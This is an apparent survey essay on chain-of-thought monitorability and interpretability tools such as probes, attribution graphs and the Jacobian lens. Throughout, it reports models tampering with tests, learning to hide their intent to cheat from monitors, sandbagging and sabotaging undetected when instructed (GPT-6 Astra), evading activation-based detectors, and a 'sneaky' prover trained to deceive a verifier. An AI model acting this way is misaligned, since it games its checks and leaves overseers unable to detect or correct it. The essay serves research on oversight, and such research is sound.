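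### What a penalty teaches

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why an unscored chain of thought can be so informative. If training rewards only the final answer, it shapes the chain of thought, much like the activations, through its contribution to that answer. The chain of thought can therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their tests.

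Suppose a model earns 1 point if its code passes the tests. Honest work passes 30% of the time, and tampering with the tests always works. The developer then adds a monitor that reads the chain of thought and deducts 0.8 points if it mentions tampering.

| What the model does | Does it mention tampering? | Average reward before the penalty | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | no | 0.3 | 0.3 |
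| Tampers | yes | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Tampers | no | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The penalty makes honest work more rewarding than open tampering, as the developer wanted. But silent tampering still gets the highest reward, and a larger penalty would not change that. Training can only reinforce what the model tries, so a model that always announces its tampering may become honest at first. If it sometimes tampers without saying so, those attempts get the full reward and become more common.

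The developer cannot tell from the monitor's alarms which of these happened. Suppose the model originally tampers in 200 of 1,000 attempts and the monitor catches 90% of them, raising 180 alarms. After training, it raises 18. The model may now tamper in only 20 attempts, with the monitor still catching 90%, or it may still tamper in 200, with the monitor catching only 9%. To find out, the developer needs evidence that does not depend on the chain of thought, such as the files the model changed.

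In a 2025 experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that rewarding the chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intention to cheat. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and had a weaker model monitor it. The monitor detected cheating better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions. The researchers then included the monitor's verdict in the reward. A small amount of this training improved the model's behaviour, but with more of it the model still cheated at a significant rate and no longer revealed its intention to the monitor. The experiment does not show how much training would produce this result in other models or with other kinds of misbehaviour.

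The answer should depend partly on whether the model can misbehave without writing anything down. In a transformer, each layer passes its results to later layers, so the model can feed a late result back into an early layer only by writing it as text and reading it again. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. If tampering requires such a series, and people can still understand what the model writes, the model cannot hide the tampering and the penalty has to change the behaviour. If tampering is easy, the model may have been mentioning it without needing to, and training can remove those mentions.

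### Indirect pressure

A developer can put pressure on the chain of thought without scoring it. The same weights usually write both the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to leave something out of its answers may start leaving it out of its reasoning too. Korbak and colleagues describe several other routes:

- People who rate answers may also see the reasoning. Their ratings then influence the learned checker that scores later answers, even if that checker never sees a chain of thought.
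- A penalty on length may lead the model to skip steps that a monitor needs.
- Developers may use a monitor to find training tasks that reward cheating, then repair those tasks. Over several training runs, the tasks that remain faulty will tend to be those in which the monitor failed to notice the cheating.

Developers also train new models on text from older ones, so a new model could inherit reasoning that omits important things.

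Researchers have observed that rewarding a model's answers can affect its reasoning, but it is hard to say how much this matters in the largest training runs. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, guesses that Anthropic's models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. He suspects the main cause is that Anthropic's models do not clearly separate thinking from answering and sometimes think in the answer itself, where training does score the text. He offers no measurements to support this.

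### Accidental grading

Anthropic and OpenAI have both discovered that graders had access to chains of thought during training when they should not have. According to Redwood Research, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's chains of thought were also exposed, apparently because Anthropic was unclear about whether it wanted to avoid such exposure.

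Redwood Research thinks that someone who knew what to look for would probably have caught the largest of these errors by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function. If 8% of inputs contain a chain of thought, the chance that none of 100 random inputs contains one is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. For the error that affected under 0.01% of samples, the same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of catching it. A developer can also test for exposure automatically by changing only the chain of thought and checking whether the reward changes.

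Redwood Research's post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later built a system to detect when graders could see the chain of thought, and found that it had made the same kind of mistake. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, graders with this access had scored 1.5% of the training attempts. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's account of what happened.

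OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found its monitorability score unchanged.

The review mostly accepts this conclusion, and estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the graders marked it down each time. That would be 1.5% × 0.1%, or 15 in every million attempts (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model might learn not to mention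 the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, so its monitorability score would not fall. The review estimates that there is around a 3% chance that the training suppressed such evidence.

OpenAI's training runs are so large that even a fraction of fifteen in a million could exceed all the training in most published experiments on the subject. OpenAI tried to address this by running experiments. All but one exposed more samples to grading than the training of any released model had, and the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties but would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with rare admissions of bad intentions, which training might remove at a different speed.

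### Can a model shape its reasoning on request?

A model that can control what appears in its chain of thought could hide things from a monitor even if no grader had ever penalised the text. OpenAI therefore measures how well models follow instructions about their reasoning. Its test suite, CoT-Control, contains over 13,000 tasks. Each combines a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

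OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and reported scores from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often stated in their chain of thought that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. In one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, control also fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

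OpenAI took these results as good news, because a model that cannot keep its reasoning in lowercase may also be unable to disguise a plan. This inference is rough, since a model could be bad at writing in lowercase but good at leaving out an intention. The test also doesn't show whether a model would try to hide anything without being asked. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's later tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at avoiding detection.

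### GPT-6 Astra

The reassuring results did not last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a large rise in control. Because long chains of thought are harder to control than short ones, OpenAI compared chains of similar length. For those between 750 and 1,250 tokens (pieces of text), the share that complied with the instruction was:

| Model | Share that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
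| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what happened with the small mathematics model.

Monitorability also fell, including in tests that gave Astra no reason to hide anything. OpenAI used the same kinds of test as Guan and colleagues, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. At most lengths, Astra's chains of thought were less informative than Sol's. Much of this was because Astra wrote shorter chains, some almost empty, that left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. In several environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length.

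The gap remained in two environments. One concerned destructive actions. In the other, the prompt included a patient's opinion about a health question, and this opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that appeared unrelated to it. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a user could sometimes learn more from the answer than a monitor could from the reasoning. Across the whole suite, monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, while monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

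When OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage without triggering the company's most urgent alarm. But when a task required written reasoning, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide that reasoning in unrelated text. In one set of sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor that could see both the reasoning and the actions caught almost all of the sabotage.

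OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its evaluations showed that the model was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Part of this difference could come from the decline in monitorability. If both models misbehaved equally often, the monitor must have caught Astra's misbehaviour only 47% as often as Sol's. Such a large difference in detection rates seems unlikely, because the serious flags concern actions such as deleting a user's data, which a monitor can often see without the chain of thought. But the comparison would be stronger if the count of misbehaviour did not depend on a monitor.

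### Why did monitorability fall?

In December 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale it was then using did not appear to reduce monitorability much. Direct grading of the chain of thought does not seem to explain the later decline, since OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading took place. It is also quite confident that changes to the network's design did not cause the increase in control. It found that this increase correlated with Astra's greater ability to work without writing out its reasoning. With its reasoning switched off, Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

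If greater ability makes the chain of thought less informative, leaving it ungraded will not be enough to keep it informative. A model that can solve a problem silently has less need to write out its reasoning, whether or not graders see it. The distinction between need and habit would also lead us to expect this, since each improvement in silent reasoning adds to the tasks where the model writes out its reasoning only from habit.

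The critical essay *Astra is hard to monitor* questions whether ability explains the whole decline. It points out that OpenAI did not consider the text used in initial training, which may now include many descriptions of how AI companies monitor chains of thought. A model could have learned from these that someone was reading its reasoning. Inc. Russia describes a later OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra that attributes the decline to network design, training methods and efforts to save computing, as well as greater ability. This does not necessarily contradict the system card, which ruled out design only as an explanation for Astra's control over its reasoning, because design could still affect how much a model needs to write.

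### What developers have agreed to do

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommend that developers build good tests of monitorability, publish the results when they release a model, and consider them when making decisions about training and release. For instance, if monitorability falls during training, a developer might release an earlier version of the model. They make no recommendation on whether users should see the chain of thought. Users who see it could report problems, but a company that displays the text will want it to look safe and inoffensive, and may start training the model to write it that way.

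*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends that, all else equal, developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice" and prefer network designs that need written reasoning for long problems. Some newer designs can carry out many steps without writing them down. The forum would accept such designs more readily if researchers could learn as much from a model's activations as they now learn from its written reasoning.

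OpenAI has followed much of this advice. It has released test data and code from its monitorability suite and added results to the reports on several older models. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now evaluates monitorability during training and before release. In the Astra report, it also promises not to accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit unless it has other ways to show that a model is well aligned, but it does not specify the limit.

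People who had agreed on the recommendations and written the 2025 paper together took opposite sides in a dispute about Astra, TNW (2026) reports. Some reports claimed that OpenAI had deliberately made Astra's reasoning less visible to improve its abilities. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off "a race into unmonitorability."

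### Is rewarding correct steps equally risky?

Neither set of recommendations rules out process supervision. Korbak and colleagues say a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising the steps greatly improved the model's behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that process supervision may turn out to be the right approach even if it makes the reasoning less informative.

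There is a good argument that rewarding correct steps is safer than penalising bad intentions, because a checker can examine a mathematical step directly. If the model writes 93² = 8,649, the checker can square 93, and a false equation would earn the reward only if the checker made a mistake. The text is only evidence of an intention, so a model can remove the evidence and keep the intention. When the model needs its written steps to reach the answer, rewarding correct ones should also improve its computation.

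The argument is weaker when the model can solve the problem without writing out the steps, because it could earn the full reward with a valid but unfaithful derivation. This will apply to more problems as models become able to do more without writing.

Rewarding correct steps can also penalize honesty. A line such as "I'll change the tests so that this passes" is not a valid step towards repairing a program, so a step checker would probably mark it down. It might also mark down GPT-5.2's remark that it remembered a parameter from a later version of the software, even though that remark revealed that the model had relied on memory. A step checker may give no reward for guesses, doubts and abandoned attempts, which can be very useful to a monitor.

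OpenAI's 2023 experiments cannot settle the question, because Lightman and colleagues used their step checker to choose among finished solutions and never trained the solver on its scores. A direct test would start from one reasoning model and train four copies on the same programming tasks, in which cheating is possible and the researchers can detect it from the code alone. The copies would receive different rewards:

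1. passing the tests only
2. passing the tests, plus a reward for each correct step
3. passing the tests, plus the same reward for correct steps, but with any step that mentions cheating left unscored
4. passing the tests, minus a penalty for mentioning an intention to cheat

After training, the researchers would count how often each copy cheats. They would then run a monitor that had played no part in training on the chains of thought, and measure how many cheating attempts it catches. They would also need to measure how often it wrongly flags honest attempts, and to compare chains of similar length, since a reward could make the text less informative just by shortening it.

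If the monitor caught as much cheating by the second copy as by the first, but much less by the fourth, OpenAI's 2023 argument would look sound, at least for programming. If detection fell for the second copy but not for the third, the drop would come from penalising admissions, and developers could avoid it by leaving those steps unscored. If detection fell for both, the model would be learning to leave out admissions even when they were never scored.

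The researchers should include some cheats that the model can carry out without a chain of thought and some that require one. They could tell these apart as METR did, by making the model act immediately and seeing whether it still succeeds. They should also vary the share of attempts that receive the extra reward or penalty, from a fraction of 1% to all of them. The results at the low end would help show whether accidents on the scale of Anthropic's and OpenAI's are likely to do damage.

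## What can be verified by looking inside the model?

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But when the researchers traced the computation behind the answer, they found no carrying. The model had done two calculations in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, because the model had memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

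Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the fact that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its own internal methods for adding during training.

The answer, 95, passes a check of the output, and the explanation passes a check of the steps because every line is valid. Editing the explanation would not show whether the model used those steps, since it wrote the explanation after the answer. Only the activations show that the explanation misdescribes how the model got the answer, and they also show that the method it did use works. A checker that rejected the answer because it found no carrying inside the network would be prescribing how to add.

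### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the answer the model has just written is correct. The simplest kind multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w*, adds the results to a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

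If a probe used only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.1, the total would be 1 and the probability about 0.73. A real probe uses thousands.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on six reasoning models with public weights. They split each chain of thought wherever the model seemed to start a new attempt, at words such as "wait" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then found the intermediate answer in each piece and compared it with the answer key. The probes learned to predict whether that answer was right from the activations at the end of the piece.

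The usual score for such a classifier is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. For one model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probes scored 0.82 on GSM8K's school arithmetic, 0.84 on the harder MATH problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Their probabilities were also fairly accurate on the kind of problem they were trained on. But a probe trained on GSM8K scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. One trained on MATH scored 0.76 on competition problems, but its probabilities were wrong by 28 percentage points on average.

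Zhang and colleagues also used a probe to stop the model once an intermediate answer looked right. This cut the generated text by up to 24% without reducing accuracy. They conclude that reasoning models contain information about whether they are right but don't use it efficiently.

However, a probe can score well without detecting whether an answer is right. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, and the test contains equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only whether a question is easy would have an AUROC of 0.81, although it would give the same score to every answer to a given question. It could even reduce the amount of text the model generates by stopping it sooner on easy questions. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) finds that few studies of this kind control for difficulty, and that researchers can read a problem's difficulty directly from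 the activations.

The control for a probe is a classifier that doesn't use the model's activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a test where the questions a model gets wrong are mostly about events after its training ended. A probe could predict these errors by detecting the year 2025 in the question. The study therefore trains a second classifier on the question's year, topic, length and keywords, and counts the probe as evidence about the inside of the model only if the probe outperforms this classifier.

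Controlling for features of the question can remove most of a probe's advantage. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. Adding activations to a classifier that used only the model's output probabilities raised its AUROC by 0.153. When the classifier already had features of the question, the gain was about 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero with the data available. In a separate test on 73 held-out pairs from 43 questions, a classifier using output probabilities and question features scored 52%, and adding the activations raised this to 69%. So the activations probably contain some information beyond the question's difficulty, but much less than a probe's score alone suggests.

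### Tracing a computation

Even a probe that passes this control shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the network uses it. Finding out whether it does requires tracing the computation. Individual neurons are poor units for this because most respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper to the work on Haiku, describes how to replace them with units that are easier to interpret.

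Much of the computation in a transformer happens in blocks of neurons called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which process one position in the text at a time. Researchers train another network, called a transcoder, to produce nearly the same output as the MLP from the same input. The transcoder has far more units than the MLP, but only a few are active at once. These units, called features, often respond to something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 9". The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

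Next, the researchers run a prompt and draw an attribution graph. Its points are the pieces of the prompt, the active features and the possible outputs, and each line shows how much one point contributed to another. A feature's contribution is roughly its activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the later feature. If "ends in 9" has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to "the sum ends in 5", it contributes 2. A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove everything that had little effect on the output.

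The graph describes the replacement model, which does not behave exactly like Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues make up the difference with "error nodes", which they cannot interpret. They also copy Haiku's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between positions in the text, without explaining them. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about Haiku, which they test by changing features in Haiku itself.

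The addition example passed a good test of this kind. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when Haiku completed the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model wrote 1998. The last digit changed as the graph had predicted, so the feature affects the output even here, where the text contains no explicit sum.

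Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these explain only a small part of what the model did. In one case study, on how Haiku determines that it lacks the information to answer a question, they had to change features by much more than their normal activation to affect the answer, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. A graph can therefore support a claim that a certain route contributed to an answer, but not that nothing else did.

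### Judging a step by its graph

Reading graphs one at a time is slow. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a classifier to detect wrong steps from them. They replaced every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder, and drew an attribution graph for each step of the model's written reasoning. They reduced each graph to the parts that carried most of the influence on the output, typically 80%, and summarised it as a list of numbers:

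- **Overall statistics:** how many features were active, how probable the output was, and how widely the model spread its probability over alternatives.
- **Feature statistics:** the average and maximum activation and influence of the features, and how many were active in each layer.
- **Shape:** how densely the features were connected, and which ones acted as hubs.

A set of small decision trees then used these numbers to predict whether the step was wrong. The feature statistics mattered most, and removing them lowered the AUROC on arithmetic from 0.92 to 0.88.

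The three tasks were evaluating true-or-false expressions, evaluating arithmetic expressions, and solving GSM8K problems. The table compares the classifier with the best method that used only output probabilities and the best method that used activations without a graph.

| | True-or-false expressions | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities, AUROC | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Activations without a graph, AUROC | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
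| Graph, AUROC | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Correct steps the graph method flags when it catches 95% of wrong ones | 79% | 37% | 80% |

The graph contains information that the simpler methods miss, but none of the methods compared checks the text of the step. For the two synthetic tasks, a program that evaluates expressions supplied the labels, so checking the text the same way would have been perfectly accurate. On GSM8K, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, supplied the labels, and people reviewed a substantial share of them. The GSM8K score therefore measures agreement with those labels, including any mistakes the reviewers did not correct. Zhao and colleagues present their method as a scientific instrument and say it needs too much computing to be a practical verifier.

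The last row of the table shows that a signal can correlate with errors and still fall far short of proving that a particular step is wrong. Only 0.2% of the steps in the true-or-false task were wrong, or 20 in every 10,000. A detector set to catch 19 of those 20 would also flag about 7,900 correct steps, so only about 1 in 400 flagged steps would be wrong.

The signs of error also differ between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on GSM8K, below the best method based on output probabilities. One trained on GSM8K scored 0.46 on the true-or-false task, slightly worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together mostly solved this, with scores of 0.91 on arithmetic and 0.71 on GSM8K, though the true-or-false score fell from 0.76 to 0.65.

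Researchers would most like to use such a detector where labeling the steps is expensive, but these results give little reason to trust it there. It could also reject a sound but unfamiliar method, because it has learned what correct work looks like only on the tasks in its training set. Zhao and colleagues plotted the graphs and found that the wrong steps fell inside the region of the correct steps, while some correct steps lay in a separate region. They describe many errors as near misses whose computations closely resemble valid ones.

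A graph can suggest why a step went wrong, which a check of the text cannot do. In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After correctly getting 14 for the inner bracket, it wrote 7 × 14 = 98, although it should have added 7 first. A checker that tested only whether the equation was true would have accepted this line. The classifier flagged it, and the graph showed that a feature in the last layer associated with multiplication was unusually active. When the researchers set that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

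These two repairs show that the features influenced the errors, but not how often such repairs work or how often they would damage correct steps. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) applies the idea to models that answer from documents they have looked up. It reports that graphs for correct answers were deeper and better connected than those for answers the documents did not support, and it describes another kind of network trained to tell them apart. This suggests that the approach extends beyond arithmetic, though the evidence is again a statistical difference between groups of answers.

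### Reading words the model does not write

An attribution graph applies to only one prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that needs fewer resources and works on any prompt once researchers have prepared it for a given model. It lists the words that a set of activations makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

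To build the lens, they took a thousand ordinary passages and calculated how a tiny change in the activations at each layer would alter the activations at the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. The average of these effects for layer ℓ is a table of numbers,

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ,

where *h*_ℓ stands for the activations at that layer and *h*_final for those at the end. Multiplying new activations by *J*_ℓ estimates their usual effect on the final layer, and the model's own output stage turns the result into a ranking of words. The averaging matters because a single passage would mix what the activations generally lead the model to write with how it happens to use them there.

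The lens can reveal intermediate results that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 completed "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, which is the order the calculation requires. Altering the activations confirmed that these layers mattered to the result. The internal steps match the ones a person would write down, unlike those in the sum of 36 and 59.

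Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the words that the lens shows. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and the lens showed "spider". When they swapped the "spider" direction in the activations with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

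The failures may have several causes. The lens has only one direction for each token, so it can miss an idea that has no single-token name. It also lists words without showing how they relate. In a further experiment, exchanges worked poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers in a form that the lens does not read well, so a number's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model is not using it.

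The lens also misses work that the model does automatically. When Sonnet continues a passage, it can break lines at about the right width, which requires keeping track of their length. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and a swap that would have changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Overall, the directions in the lens account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

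Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to study written reasoning. At each position, they removed the ten most active lens directions, except those for words the model was about to write. This harmed Sonnet's answers to GSM8K problems much more when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its working. They suggest that the written steps store what the model would otherwise have to hold in its activations.

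The lens could still help to find bad intentions. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed the words "secretly" and "trick", and such signs appeared even on prompts where the model behaved normally. But Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring these words is enough. Misbehaviour that a model has practised often enough could become as automatic as breaking lines, and the lens would then show no words for it.

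### Proofs about a network

All the evidence so far comes from experiments, and a new input could always be an exception. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues asked whether understanding a network's internals could lead to a proof about its behaviour. They wanted to prove a lower bound on accuracy, such as "this network is right on at least 95% of all possible inputs".

Running the network on every possible input would give its exact accuracy but take a long time. A compact proof uses knowledge of how the network works to avoid most of the runs, but it usually gives a weaker bound on accuracy.

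Consider a network that receives two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and has to return the larger. Suppose that someone works out that it gives each number a score, equal to the number plus a small error, and picks the one with the higher score. Three proofs are possible:

| Proof | What it checks | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every pair | 10,000 pairs | 100% |
| Measure the error for each number, and find that none exceeds 0.9 | 100 numbers | 98.0% |
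| Calculate one rough limit on all the errors, which comes to 5 | one limit | 81.1% |

If no error exceeds 0.9, two errors together can close a gap of at most 1.8, so the network must be right whenever the numbers differ by at least 2. It also cannot be wrong when they are equal. The proof therefore has to assume the network is wrong only for the 198 of the 10,000 pairs that differ by exactly 1. With the rough limit of 5, it has to assume this for all 1,890 pairs that differ by 1 to 10. The network is the same in every row and never makes a mistake.

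Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 very small transformers trained to return the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more accurate account of it gave a tighter bound. A compact proof is therefore a strict test of an explanation, because anything the explanation omits weakens the guarantee. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern, which accumulate through the computation. A short proof must assume that they all push in the wrong direction.

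Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues later applied the same test to published explanations of small networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof took a third of the time needed to run the network on every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not obtain a useful guarantee using only the explanations from earlier studies, though these had seemed plausible.

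These are toy networks, and nobody appears to have a comparable proof for a large language model. A bound on accuracy requires an exact specification, and a bound below 100% cannot confirm any particular answer. The proof can use any mechanism that someone can describe, but it favours simple ones. A network that was always right for complicated reasons would get a weak bound, so a developer who insisted on short proofs would be choosing between networks partly by how they compute.

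### Access and training

Without Claude's weights, outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's experiments on the same models, but they can try the methods on open ones. Zhao and colleagues released their data and transcoders, and the article *J-Space*, on Hugging Face's website, sets out to reproduce a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model. This helps establish that a method works in general. To learn what happened inside a particular commercial model, outsiders still have to rely on the developer or an auditor with access.

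Nwadike and colleagues have a more fundamental reason for preferring written reasoning. They define reasoning as a search in which the model decides at each point what to do next and when to stop. Because a transformer has to write down its progress in a long search, an attribution graph for one step would show only a small part of the search. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues avoided reasoning models because searching and backtracking would have obscured the computation in each step. This is a good argument for keeping the text as the main record of long reasoning, but it is weaker for short calculations such as 36 + 59, where the written account was wrong and the error could be found only by examining the activations.

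A more serious problem arises if developers train a model against such a detector. The small probe described earlier gave a probability of 0.73 for activations of 2 and −1. Suppose it detects deception, and the rest of the network uses only the first activation to decide what to write. Training that penalises a high probability could move the second activation from −1 to −5. The probe's total would fall from 1 to −1 and its probability to 0.27, but the model would behave as before.

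Detectors of this kind can fail even when the model's weights haven't changed. In 2024 Luke Bailey, Alex Serrano and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model comply with harmful requests while its activations looked harmless. In one test, they reduced a detector's success rate from 100% to 0% while 90% of the attacks still worked. On a more complex task, writing database queries, inputs that evaded the detector also made the model perform worse. This suggests that some computations are harder to disguise than others, as with the steps a model has to write down.

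Training can also change a detector's readings without targeting the detector. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens even when nobody interrupted, and the model behaved better, although the training had never directly rewarded better behaviour. A developer who saw only the words could not tell whether they affected the model's decisions or had just become common in its activations. To test this, the researchers removed the directions for 63 ethics-related words. The trained model's score on a deception benchmark, where lower is better, rose from 0.05 to 0.23. This undid part of the improvement, so at least some of the words were influencing the model's behaviour.

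## What does the demand for checkable reasoning cost a model?

A developer who wants a model's work to be easy to check may ask it to write for a weaker reader, answer in a fixed format and reason in words. The developer may also train it mainly on problems with known answers. Any of these could make the model less accurate or narrow what it can do. Researchers have measured the effects of readability and format in controlled experiments, but the effects of reasoning in words and of training mainly on problems with known answers are harder to isolate.

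### Writing for a weaker reader

Training a model only to get right answers can make its solutions hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model this way on school arithmetic. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

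To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues adapted a game from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). In this game, the prover and verifier of an interactive proof are two neural networks that learn by playing against each other. The verifier is trained to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover is trained to make the verifier answer yes, whatever the truth. In one example, the question was whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of a spot in the image, and the verifier learned to look there. When there was no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing spot it could find, and the verifier answered no.

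If the prover chooses its strategy first, the verifier can use any informative message to its own advantage, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier chooses first, without having seen the question, the prover has to meet a fixed standard. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this second version are exactly the protocols that are both sound and complete. In their experiments, verifiers trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

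Kirchner and colleagues used problems with numerical answers, so their prover needed two roles. The helpful prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions, and the deceptive prover, which they call "sneaky", for convincing it with incorrect ones. One large model played both roles, following different instructions for each. The verifier was a much smaller model, typically with about a thousandth of the prover's initial training computation.

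In each round of training, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using an answer key and examples from earlier provers. The prover then trained against that verifier in both roles. The deceptive prover's successful tricks became examples for the next verifier, so the prover had to find new ones.

The deceptive prover's tricks became subtler over successive rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the prover set up the calculation correctly and then claimed that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 15 × 5 = 75. The arithmetic is correct in both steps, but the first step multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three.

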